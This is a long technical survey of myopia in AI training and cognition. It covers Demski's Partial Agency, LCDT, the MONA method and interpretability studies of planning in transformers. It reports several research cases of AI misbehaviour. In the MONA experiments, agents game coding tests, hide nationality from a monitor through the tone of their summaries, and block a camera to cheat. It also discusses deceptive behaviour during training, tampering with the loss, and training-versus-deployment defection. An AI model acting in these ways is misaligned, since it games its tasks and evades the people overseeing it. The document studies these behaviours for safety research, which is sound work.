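Little of this work compares a base model with its post-trained version. The word "base" can mislead, because in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* it means instruction-tuned models that the researchers had not yet fine-tuned. Mazeika and colleagues used chat models for most of their experiments. They suggest that large models' preferences converge because their pretraining data overlap, but testing this would require measuring those preferences before post-training.

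A base model asked to reply with only "A" or "B" may continue with a third option or another question. In a similar preference test, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers as its next token and rescaling them to add up to one. The same method could compare a base model and its post-trained successor on identical text, without requiring either to follow instructions.

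The larger problem is that a predictor's coherence can depend on whether the writers it learned from agree with each other. Suppose the training text contains three equally common kinds of writer, each with consistent preferences. The first ranks parks above libraries above pools, the second ranks libraries above pools above parks, and the third ranks pools above parks above libraries. An accurate predictor that can't tell which kind is writing gives a probability of two thirds to parks over libraries, libraries over pools, and pools over parks. Its answers form a cycle even though none of the writers' preferences do. If all the writers agreed, the same predictor would look coherent. In neither case would its answers be evidence about its own preferences.

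A fair test therefore has to compare the model's answers with what the writers in question would actually say, not with indifference. Survey results that were not in the training data could provide the comparison. A model might have an unconditional preference if it predicted some groups' answers accurately but leaned towards one policy for many unrelated groups by more than ordinary error would explain. The experimenter would then have to check whether the same lean appears in forecasts that can affect the outcome, as in the test with the two kinds of depositors.

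The block-building method also helps in looking for bias in a base model's forecasts of bank runs. An experimenter should first check that the model can work out the honest forecast when nothing depends on it. The prompt should imitate documents by many authors, including careful ones, because a transcript of a lazy forecaster makes lazy forecasts more likely. Repeating the procedure on copies of the model saved during pretraining and post-training would show when a bias first appeared.

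## Myopia as a property of objectives and decision procedures

A model with stable preferences could still make honest forecasts if it gave no weight to what its forecasts cause. AI safety researchers call this kind of indifference myopia. It always has a boundary, such as the current token, answer or conversation, beyond which effects do not count. The word covers two properties. A myopic *objective* gives an output no credit for its effects past the boundary, and a myopic *decision procedure* ignores those effects when it chooses.

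### Two conditions

Let z stand for everything that happens up to the boundary and w for everything after it. If C(z, w) is the credit that training gives an output, the objective is myopic when

C(z, w) = C(z, w′) for all w and w′.

A decision procedure starts from a model M of what each option would lead to. It is myopic when

choice(M) = choice(M′)

for any two models that make the same predictions up to the boundary, however much they disagree about what follows.

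An imaginary gardening robot shows that neither condition implies the other. At step one, it can sell a seed for 1 coin or plant it, which earns nothing yet. In a real garden, planting earns 3 coins at step two and selling earns nothing more. The boundary is the end of step one.

Suppose developers train the robot in a simulator where nothing grows and step two pays 1 coin whatever the robot does. They credit the robot's choice only with the coins from step one, so the objective is myopic. A robot that adds up the coins from both steps expects 2 from selling and 1 from planting, so it sells and gets the highest possible score. In a real garden, the same robot would plant. Its decision procedure is not myopic, and nothing in training would have corrected that.

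Now suppose they train the robot in a real garden and credit its choice with the coins from both steps. This objective is not myopic, and it favours planting. But the robot may have learned to push seeds into dark soil without predicting what happens in step two. It would then keep planting even if somebody sterilised the soil and told it so. Its decision procedure would be myopic even though its training objective was not.

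In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) draw the same distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, and use "myopia" to mean myopic cognition. Their simplest example is an agent that values only the present moment and tries to imitate a person. They point out that it would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. But it could still do harm by mistake. If it saw somebody buy paperclips and wrongly concluded that people want as many as possible, it would start making them.

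### Why learning leaves some gains unclaimed

Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, the first in the sequence of the same name, starts from the observation that systems trained to predict mostly learn to fit their beliefs to the world, rather than to make those beliefs come true by changing it. This is puzzling because a process that selects for high scores might be expected to favour any trick that raises them.

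Demski compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver's strategy affects the result directly, through what the driver does, and indirectly, because an opponent who knows the strategy reacts to it. A driver with a reputation for going straight wins more often. Taking the opponent as given is another example of a stop-gradient, and a learner that finds the best move in each round this way never gets the benefit of such a reputation.

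Supervised learning has a similar gap. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly wrong in a way that made the next question much easier. Training penalises the wrong answer, while the gain on the next question reinforces the parts of the network that answered it well, which need not be the parts that made it easy. Demski likens the parts that benefit from the manipulation without being penalised for it to parasites. Over time, they displace the manipulation they depend on.

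In the discussion of the essay, Rohin Shah suggested that the effect comes from treating data points as independent. Demski replied that the argument also covers Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weights every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence. A calculation original to this reference illustrates this. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis scores 0.1 bits worse on every odd-numbered question in order to make the even-numbered ones easier, while a rival avoids that loss and does just as well on the even ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the rival's relative weight by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, for each pair of questions. A rival that starts with a thousandth of the manipulative hypothesis's weight therefore matches it after about 100 pairs.

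Demski lists some exceptions to the argument. The same parts of a network might happen to both manipulate and benefit from the manipulation. An optimiser that forms inside the network could receive all the credit, leaving no room for parasites. Evan Hubinger added that a system with long-term aims might behave myopically during training to deceive its developers.

Wei Dai raised a different problem, which arises within a single question. A network might learn to minimize the number in the memory cell that stores the loss. Once it was capable enough, it could overwrite the cell instead of improving its answer. This aim concerns only the current question, so myopia about later questions doesn't rule it out. Demski agreed and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than changing only one's beliefs.

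### Giving each decision its own weights

In *Defining Myopia*, a later essay in the sequence, Demski gives every decision its own list of weights. The weight f_n(i) is how much decision n should value the reward r_i at step i, so decision n aims at

f_n(1) r_1 + f_n(2) r_2 + f_n(3) r_3 + …

"Absolute" myopia means a weight of 1 on the decision's own step and 0 on every other step. With weights of (1, 0) for the first decision, the gardening robot sells its seed, and with (1, 1) it plants. More generally, an objective is myopic if no single list of weights works for every decision. Ordinary discounting, which shrinks rewards by a constant proportion at each step, is not myopic in this sense, because every decision still ranks future outcomes the same way.

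Demski also describes myopia as refusing certain improvements that would benefit every step. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is an example, because cooperating at every step would make every step go better.

Neither definition fully captures what people want from a forecaster. In the bank example, any run happens before the forecaster is scored on that forecast, so absolute myopia allows it to publish 0.835, the forecast that exploits its influence. Demski acknowledges that weights on rewards cannot rule out choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies. To rule this out, the boundary has to lie at the output itself, with the outcome taken as given when the forecast is scored, as in supervised learning on recorded runs.

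### Token, document and episode

For a language model, where the boundary lies depends on the training method and on whether credit goes to the output or to the computation that produced it.

| Boundary | What earns credit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Predicting this token well | The probabilities that a model outputs in pretraining |
| Document | Also, helping to predict later tokens of the same text | The internal computation behind those probabilities |
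| Episode | Also, anything the output causes before the task or conversation ends | Reinforcement learning with a score for the whole response |

The first two rows describe the same formula. For a text x_1, x_2, …, the loss is

L = −Σ_t ln p_t(x_t),

where p_t is the list of probabilities that the network gives at position t. The formula contains no sampled tokens, so changing p_t changes only the term for position t.

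In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions can also read numbers that the network computed at earlier ones. Call the numbers at position t h_t. They affect the prediction at t and all the predictions after it, so their gradient is a sum:

∂L/∂h_t = ∂L_t/∂h_t + ∂L_{t+1}/∂h_t + ∂L_{t+2}/∂h_t + …

Here L_t is the loss at position t. Every term after the first rewards computation at position t for its help with later tokens.

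Suppose a network reading a couplet prepares a list of rhymes at the end of the first line. This raises its loss there by 0.02 bits and lowers it by 0.5 bits when the rhyme arrives, so the total loss falls by 0.48 bits and training favours preparing the list. But the network gains nothing by steering the poem towards an easy rhyme. If the first line in the file ends with "orange", shifting probability to "day" raises the loss on that word without changing the file. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to establish whether real transformers make such trades.

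Demski's parasites therefore have less opportunity within a document than between documents. Within a document, the gradient traces a later prediction back to the early computation that made it possible and reinforces that computation, which prepares the model to predict text that already exists.

### Lonely causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the option with the best expected effects. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a "lonely" version that leaves out effects on other agents' choices. Most kinds of myopia instead limit how far into the future effects count.

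LCDT needs a causal graph that labels which variables are agents' decisions. Before comparing its options, an LCDT agent traces every path from its current decision to another decision, including its own later ones, and cuts the last arrow on each path. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed prior, which is what it expected to do before it began to choose. It then picks the best option in the altered graph. The agent may know that the cut arrows exist and can use them when learning about the world, but it ignores them only when deciding.

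Shimi and Hubinger want to remove the incentive to deceive. In one of their test problems, an agent earns a point each time it copies a person's move. In the last round the person moves at random, unless the agent got every earlier round wrong, in which case the person copies the agent. Suppose there are three early rounds and a match in the last earns 10 points. A CDT agent fails the first three rounds to get the 10 points, since honest copying has an expected score of only 3 + 5 = 8. An LCDT agent copies honestly, because its causal graph has no link from its own moves to the person's last move.

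In another problem, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating leads to a stage where defecting earns 4. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give one third, the usual answer to a classic puzzle with different payoffs.) The best policy is therefore to cooperate in training some of the time to reach the larger reward. An LCDT agent assumes that it cannot influence the overseer, so it always defects, and the developers find out during training.

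In the bank example, depositors are agents, so LCDT removes the causal link from the forecast to their withdrawals. The following calculation is original to this reference. If the forecaster expected beforehand to publish m on average, it puts the chance of a run at 0.2 + 0.6m, whatever it publishes now. Its best forecast under the log score is therefore 0.2 + 0.6m.

| Forecast it expected to give | Forecast it publishes | True chance of a run |
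|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.356 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.644 |

The forecaster never exploits its influence, but it is accurate only if it already expected to publish 0.5, the self-consistent value. If it used each forecast as the prior for the next, its forecasts would approach 0.5 in the same steps as under retraining.

### Objections to LCDT

The result for the bank depends on the forecaster's model labelling depositors as agents. If the model treats withdrawals as a mechanical response to a number in the newspaper, LCDT leaves the arrow in place and publishes 0.835 or 0.165, as CDT would. Shimi and Hubinger concede that the guarantees disappear if the model represents a person as a set of parts, none of which is an agent. They hope that a system trained on human text would label agents by default and, like people, label too many rather than too few. A bank whose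 largest depositors are trading programs would be a useful test, since the system might not label the programs as agents.

Another objection is that an LCDT agent can change the effects of people's choices without changing the choices themselves. Joe Collman imagined an agent that rewires two buttons so that each has the other's effect. The agent correctly assumes that the person will press the same button as before, and that press now produces the result the agent wants. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an overseer could notice it.

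Collman also asked what an LCDT agent should expect if it burns somebody's kite, since its graph can imply both that the kite no longer exists and that the owner is probably still flying it. Another commenter, who works on related designs, replied that the calculation still gives an answer, though an odd one in which the owner mimes flying an invisible kite. It is harder to say what such an agent would do to people, since it ignores how its actions affect their choices. It might also delete itself to free disk space, on the assumption that its future self would carry on as before. Hubinger accepted this. He sees the purpose of LCDT as making bad behaviour appear in training, where developers can correct it.

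These limits make LCDT a poor basis for an assistant. An LCDT agent would see no reason to ask someone to open a door. Shimi and Hubinger propose using LCDT for imitation instead, ideally of HCH, a hypothetical setup in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who have their own copies to help them. Collman pointed out that an accurate simulation of people may contain parts that count as agents, and an LCDT agent would then believe that it could not influence its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern.

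LCDT also does not exclude every long-term plan. An agent might start building a paperclip factory if its prior already leads it to expect that its later self will continue the work. The path from the building work to the paperclips must pass through no other decision that the agent needs to influence.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues' training method, MONA, makes the objective myopic. In state s, it trains the model towards the action a with the highest value of

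r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces the estimate with the rewards that actually follow.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The first was the coding task described earlier, in which they told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. When asked to sort a list after about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a solution that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a normal sorting function.

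In the second environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher without triggering the monitor, because it had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Swapping the nationality on otherwise identical applications greatly reduced its score but had little effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

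The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the game ends if a camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to block the camera's view with one box so that it can push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's released data, that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% and 99.9%.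 MONA also eliminated cheating in an agent that always cheated at the start, so it does more than steer exploration away from cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps the agents in the grid optimised over, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. Agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was noisy, and to learn it at all when there was no approval. When blocking the camera took more boxes, cheating appeared only at longer horizons.

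However, a shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer or less effective. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and ends with −91. A myopic agent could likewise take the first steps of a long scheme by luck. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for such schemes, but it means they cannot prove that MONA rules the schemes out. They also warn that a model might cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training, and no change to this objective would prevent that.

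### Where the approval comes from

A myopic objective stays myopic only if approval doesn't depend on later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using the result as approval. Training still optimised one step, but the score for that step now depended on the outcome of the next, and the model being trained learned to encode nationality in a tone that swayed the frozen copy.

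Overseers can construct approval in a range of ways. At the safe end, they ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the model continues. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and approves whatever led to a high reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath tried using approval from trained classifiers, which estimate how likely an action is to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agent had probably not learned much, because Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against roughly a million in the original experiment. The low rate of cheating is therefore only weak evidence that this kind of approval prevents cheating.

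### Long-term ends at second hand

MONA's theory contains the clearest case of a myopic objective that produces far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, choosing the best single step is optimal for the whole task. If the approval comes from an imperfect expert, the resulting policy does at least as well as that expert. The gardening robot would plant its seed, because 0 coins plus an approval of 3 is more than 1 coin plus an approval of 0.

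Imitation has the same effect. A robot that earns a point for doing what a gardener would do also plants, even though it gets its point immediately. One reader of the LCDT proposal objected that imitating a far-sighted person requires thinking about the distant future. Shimi agreed that it may, but said the imitator does so only to work out what the person would do next. It has no reason to choose an action that would make the person easier to predict later.

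The argument that myopic systems can act for long-term ends is therefore sound, and myopia does not guarantee harmless behaviour. A myopic imitator of a deceptive person will deceive. However, the foresight behind its behaviour comes from the person it imitates, and an experiment can check this. Suppose seeds stop growing, and the robot knows but the gardener does not. A robot that maximises coins over both steps will sell its seeds, while one that imitates the gardener will keep planting them, because the gardener would.

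A chain of short-term objectives can also serve a long-term end. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun (2026) considers a model that cares only about reward it will receive within about a month. To get a forecast of a November election from it in August, developers ask what it will predict in September about its October forecast. They score each answer against the next one, and the October answer against the election result. Each step is myopic, but the August answer should match the model's best guess about the November result.

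The chain also carries other influences back to earlier forecasts. Arun notes that if misaligned AI systems were going to control the reward by November, the October forecaster would say whatever those systems would reward, and the earlier forecasters would predict this. Forecasts that affect their own outcome also remain a problem. One possible remedy Arun mentions, from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), is a predictor that, like an LCDT agent, ignores how its predictions influence other agents.

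The robot's experiment can be adapted to text, in a version original to this reference. The crank who wants the bank to fail is writing his column, and the prompt includes an editor's note, which he has not seen, that depositors now do the opposite of what they read. A predictor that only imitates him should still have him announce that a run is certain, because he would write that. If the predictor wanted the run itself, it would have a reason to make him announce that a run is impossible.

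## Whether a transformer computes for tokens it has not reached

Pretraining on a fixed file rewards a network for early computation that helps predict later text, but not for changing that text. Whether trained networks prepare in this way is a separate question from whether their objective or decision procedure is myopic. A network's internal cognition is myopic if the computation at each position serves only the prediction at that position.

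A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every position in the text has a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds what the network has computed there so far. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Every position gets the same number of layers, so a calculation too long for one position may succeed only if earlier positions do part of it.

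### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier hidden states clearly help with later predictions, and Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes information for later predictions even though it doesn't help with the current one. Under the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the network computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too. For example, a network reading a detective story may work out that the butler is speaking because this helps predict his next word, and the same fact helps again ten words later.

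To tell these apart, they trained networks without rewarding preparation for later tokens. In this myopic training, later positions read a copy of the earlier hidden states that passes no gradient back. This is another stop-gradient, inside the network instead of between a forecast and its readers. Later positions can still use any breadcrumbs in the earlier states, but the loss at later positions doesn't train earlier ones to produce them.

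Let ℓ_i(θ_past, θ_now) be the average loss at position i when the earlier positions use the weights θ_past and position i uses θ_now. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ_i(θ, θ). Weights θ* are myopic if

Σ_i ℓ_i(θ*, θ*) ≤ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ*, θ) for every θ.

The weights θ* are myopic if no other weights would predict better at the current position, given what θ* computed at the earlier ones. The *myopia gap* is how much higher the best myopic network's loss is than the best ordinary network's, and it should be small if breadcrumbs explain nearly everything. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches myopic weights under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. Real transformers don't meet these conditions, so the measured gaps are estimates.

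### Tasks that need preparation

The researchers first built a task that should favor computing values before they are needed. At each position, the network receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. On tails, the right answer is x. On heads, which come up with probability p, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The current number's sine never helps with the current answer, but a small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does best to compute each one when its number arrives and add them up later if necessary.

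| Chance that the sum is needed (p) | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by p. A network that always answers zero gets 1.26, and the myopic networks did little better. The ordinary ones learned the task even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. After one layer, linear probes found each sine in the hidden state at its own position, and after two layers they found the previous ten sines as well. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x has almost no linear relationship with sin(10x).

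Wu and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network got every digit right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. In another test, the researchers padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. These zeros are trivial to predict, so a network that works only for the current position has nothing to compute at those positions. Padding the numbers to ten digits instead of five lowered the myopic network's accuracy on the longest problems from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network's accuracy rose to 99%, apparently because it used the padding positions to work on the product.

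### Ordinary text

These tasks show that transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens, but predicting ordinary text may seldom require it. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Network | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, reading the ordinary network's earlier states | 3.26 |
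| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. The ordinary network gains 2.05 from access to earlier positions, and the myopic network keeps 94% of that benefit, so most of it comes from breadcrumbs. The myopic network was better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind. The ordinary network gives up only 0.02 in accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones (third row). A LessWrong writer guessed in *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* that preparation might affect the tokens a model outputs early in a text, but not by much. That looks right for a network this small.

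Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models, base models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened steadily from 70 million parameters upwards. This is direct evidence about text predictors, but some of the gap could come from switching training methods partway through. The larger models would have needed too much data to train from scratch, so the researchers started from ordinary pretrained weights and continued with one method or the other. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the comparison can't detect preparation for anything further ahead. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

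*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) looks for the two mechanisms inside Gemma 2, a Google model. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from a hidden state, then checked which features the maps relied on. Pre-cached features contributed less than features that serve the current prediction, which the researchers take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is good evidence that being able to read future tokens from a hidden state is a poor measure of preparation, but weaker evidence that preparation is rare, because a pre-cached feature need not identify any later token. In the artificial task, for example, each sine is useless for guessing a later answer until the coin lands and the other nine sines are known.

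### The rabbit and the carrot

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's lightweight commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line by choosing each word for its immediate fit and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

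To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence one another. Much of the choice of the final word took place at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which made the final word more likely. Both candidates were active at once, but search guided by an objective would also require the network to compare them by some standard that it represents.

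Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", trying one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, after a first line about clouds and rain, injecting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green".

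The 70% figure measures how well the model writes towards a word that someone else has inserted. It doesn't measure how often the model picks a word in advance by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the tool may have missed the features. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

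### Probes and interventions

Interventions like these are much stronger evidence than probes. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used only probes. They took the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small networks to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
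- the animal that would appear in a story
- the multiple-choice answer that would follow an explanation
- whether an answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes beat chance on four base models and on their fine-tuned versions, though length and number of steps were harder to predict for the base models. Among fine-tuned models of the same family, the probes did better on larger ones. The models could hardly report this information themselves. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths.

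Dong and colleagues call this planning, but leave open whether the representations influence the response. Question difficulty is a simpler explanation for some of the results. Hard maths problems take more steps and obscure medical questions get more wrong answers, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also beat chance. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a probe could predict many future tokens when a model is just counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan.

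A stricter proposed definition of planning has two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later, but it would write "is" next even without that representation, so only the first condition holds.

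Hanna and Ameisen tested this by intervening on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with either "a" or "an". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying their strength by five corrected many errors. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers froze the model's other features, so it seems to pass through an intermediate step that selects the article.

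This is planning by their definition, but it doesn't violate myopia of internal cognition. The choice of article depends on the noun, and the article is the next token, so Wu and colleagues' myopic training would also reward looking ahead to "accountant". Couplets are a better test because the rhyme may be eight words away. With couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom wrote towards it.

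Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both probing and intervention to the same couplets, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at the line break with states from other runs. This made a real difference only in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads carried about 90% of the rhyme information to the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the rhyme word in the first line when producing the second, so the probes had found information at the line break that those models weren't using.

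*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning far more widely, in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but it uses a looser target, a family of rhyming sounds rather than one particular word. The project also draws on earlier work, described on its page on Manifund, a research funding site, that made a model rhyme with a chosen family by adding directions called steering vectors to its hidden states. Steering shows that a model can use such a representation when someone supplies it, whereas Ma and Rui tested whether models rely on the one they form themselves. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

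For reasoning that a model writes out, the evidence so far comes from probing hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that these states mostly contain information about only a short stretch of the reasoning ahead, and that the model works step by step.

### Preparation and preferences

A model that chooses the middle of a line to suit its ending seems to be steering towards an outcome. But a predictor with no stake in the ending would behave in the same way, because poets choose their middle words to reach their rhymes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of poets who wrote the carrot line are heading for "rabbit" and 30% for "habit". At some point in the next line, 30% of those heading for "rabbit" would write "like", compared with 10% of those heading for "habit". The best prediction for "like" is then

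0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24.

If an experimenter removes "rabbit" from this calculation, the prediction falls to 0.10. A model that only predicts what poets would write would therefore also change the words it writes mid-line when someone suppressed the planned rhyme.

As in the earlier couplet example, pretraining does not reward the network for steering the poem towards an easy rhyme. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training blind to consequences, but argues that models like GPT do think about the future of a text.

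Commercial assistants such as Claude 3.5 Haiku have had further training, and rewards for whole responses can favour steering their own text. Even so, a planned rhyme is a word on the page, and a preference about the world needs a target beyond the page. A network continuing the crank's column might settle on "certain to fail" several sentences early and write towards it, simply because the crank would. The earlier test, with an editor's note that the crank has not seen, could separate the two cases if an experimenter applied it to the plan as well as to the finished text. If the news that depositors now do the opposite of what they read changed the planned ending, that would be some evidence that the network's target was the bank. (This extension of the test is original to this reference.)

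A network that never prepared for later tokens could still have a preference about the world. In the bank example, the forecast is a single number, and a network could work out in one step which number would cause a run. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers may be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute is for the next token. Myopic training would make it harder for a network to carry a plan from one token to the next, but it would not remove a bias that acts within a single prediction.

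## Internal search and represented objectives

A network that prepares a rhyme early has represented a possible ending, but it may not have compared that ending with any others. A stricter test is whether the network compares options using an objective it represents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A trained network that does this is called a "mesa-optimiser".

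The network's objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine developers who reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and developers can't tell which until they test it in mazes with blue doors. Similarly, a text predictor trained on log loss might use any objective that gives low loss on the training text to guide its search.

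In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition mechanistic and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, although its designer did search. The definition has four parts that experimenters can check separately:

| Part | What would count as evidence |
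|---|---|
| A set of options | The network represents two or more candidates before it produces its output |
| A represented objective | Some internal quantity tracks how well each candidate does by a single standard |
| A comparison | A high value for one candidate suppresses the others |
| A choice that depends on it | Changing the quantity changes the output in the expected direction |

### Optimising without searching

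Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation by what a whole physical system does. An optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A tree is an optimising system because it keeps growing towards its full size after somebody cuts off a branch. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is one too. Neither searches through options, so neither is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

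Conversely, a program that lists thirty chess moves, scores each one once and prints the best has all four parts of an internal search, but by itself it isn't an optimising system in Flint's sense. If somebody overwrites one of the scores halfway through, the program may print a bad move, and nothing will correct the mistake. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess meets both definitions, because changing the guess from 1.4 to 3 only delays the answer.

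The bank example meets Flint's definition when the newspaper keeps retraining its forecaster. (This application is original to this reference.) The forecasts approach 0.5 from any starting point, and they would return to it if an editor once printed 0.9 by mistake. But nothing in the process searches for 0.5, since each retraining only fits the forecaster to the latest record of bank runs. A system can therefore converge on an outcome without any part of it representing that outcome as a goal.

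### Gradient descent inside the network

The best-known candidate for internal optimisation in a predictor is in-context learning, in which a frozen network picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers x_i and y_i, followed by a new x whose y is missing. One way to fill the gap is to fit a line y = Wx by gradient descent on the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i)².

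Starting from W = 0, a single step of size η leads to the prediction

(η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i x).

Attention computes sums of this kind because it adds up the values at earlier positions, weighting each by how well its position matches the current one. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is the right answer.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of simplified "linear" attention can carry out exactly this step. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems. Its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, and so did the loss of a layer whose weights lay between the trained ones and those in the proof.

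Those networks trained only on regression problems. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to text prediction by training transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Early layers learned to store each observation s together with the one before it. Later layers then fitted a rule Φ for getting from one observation to the next, by reducing

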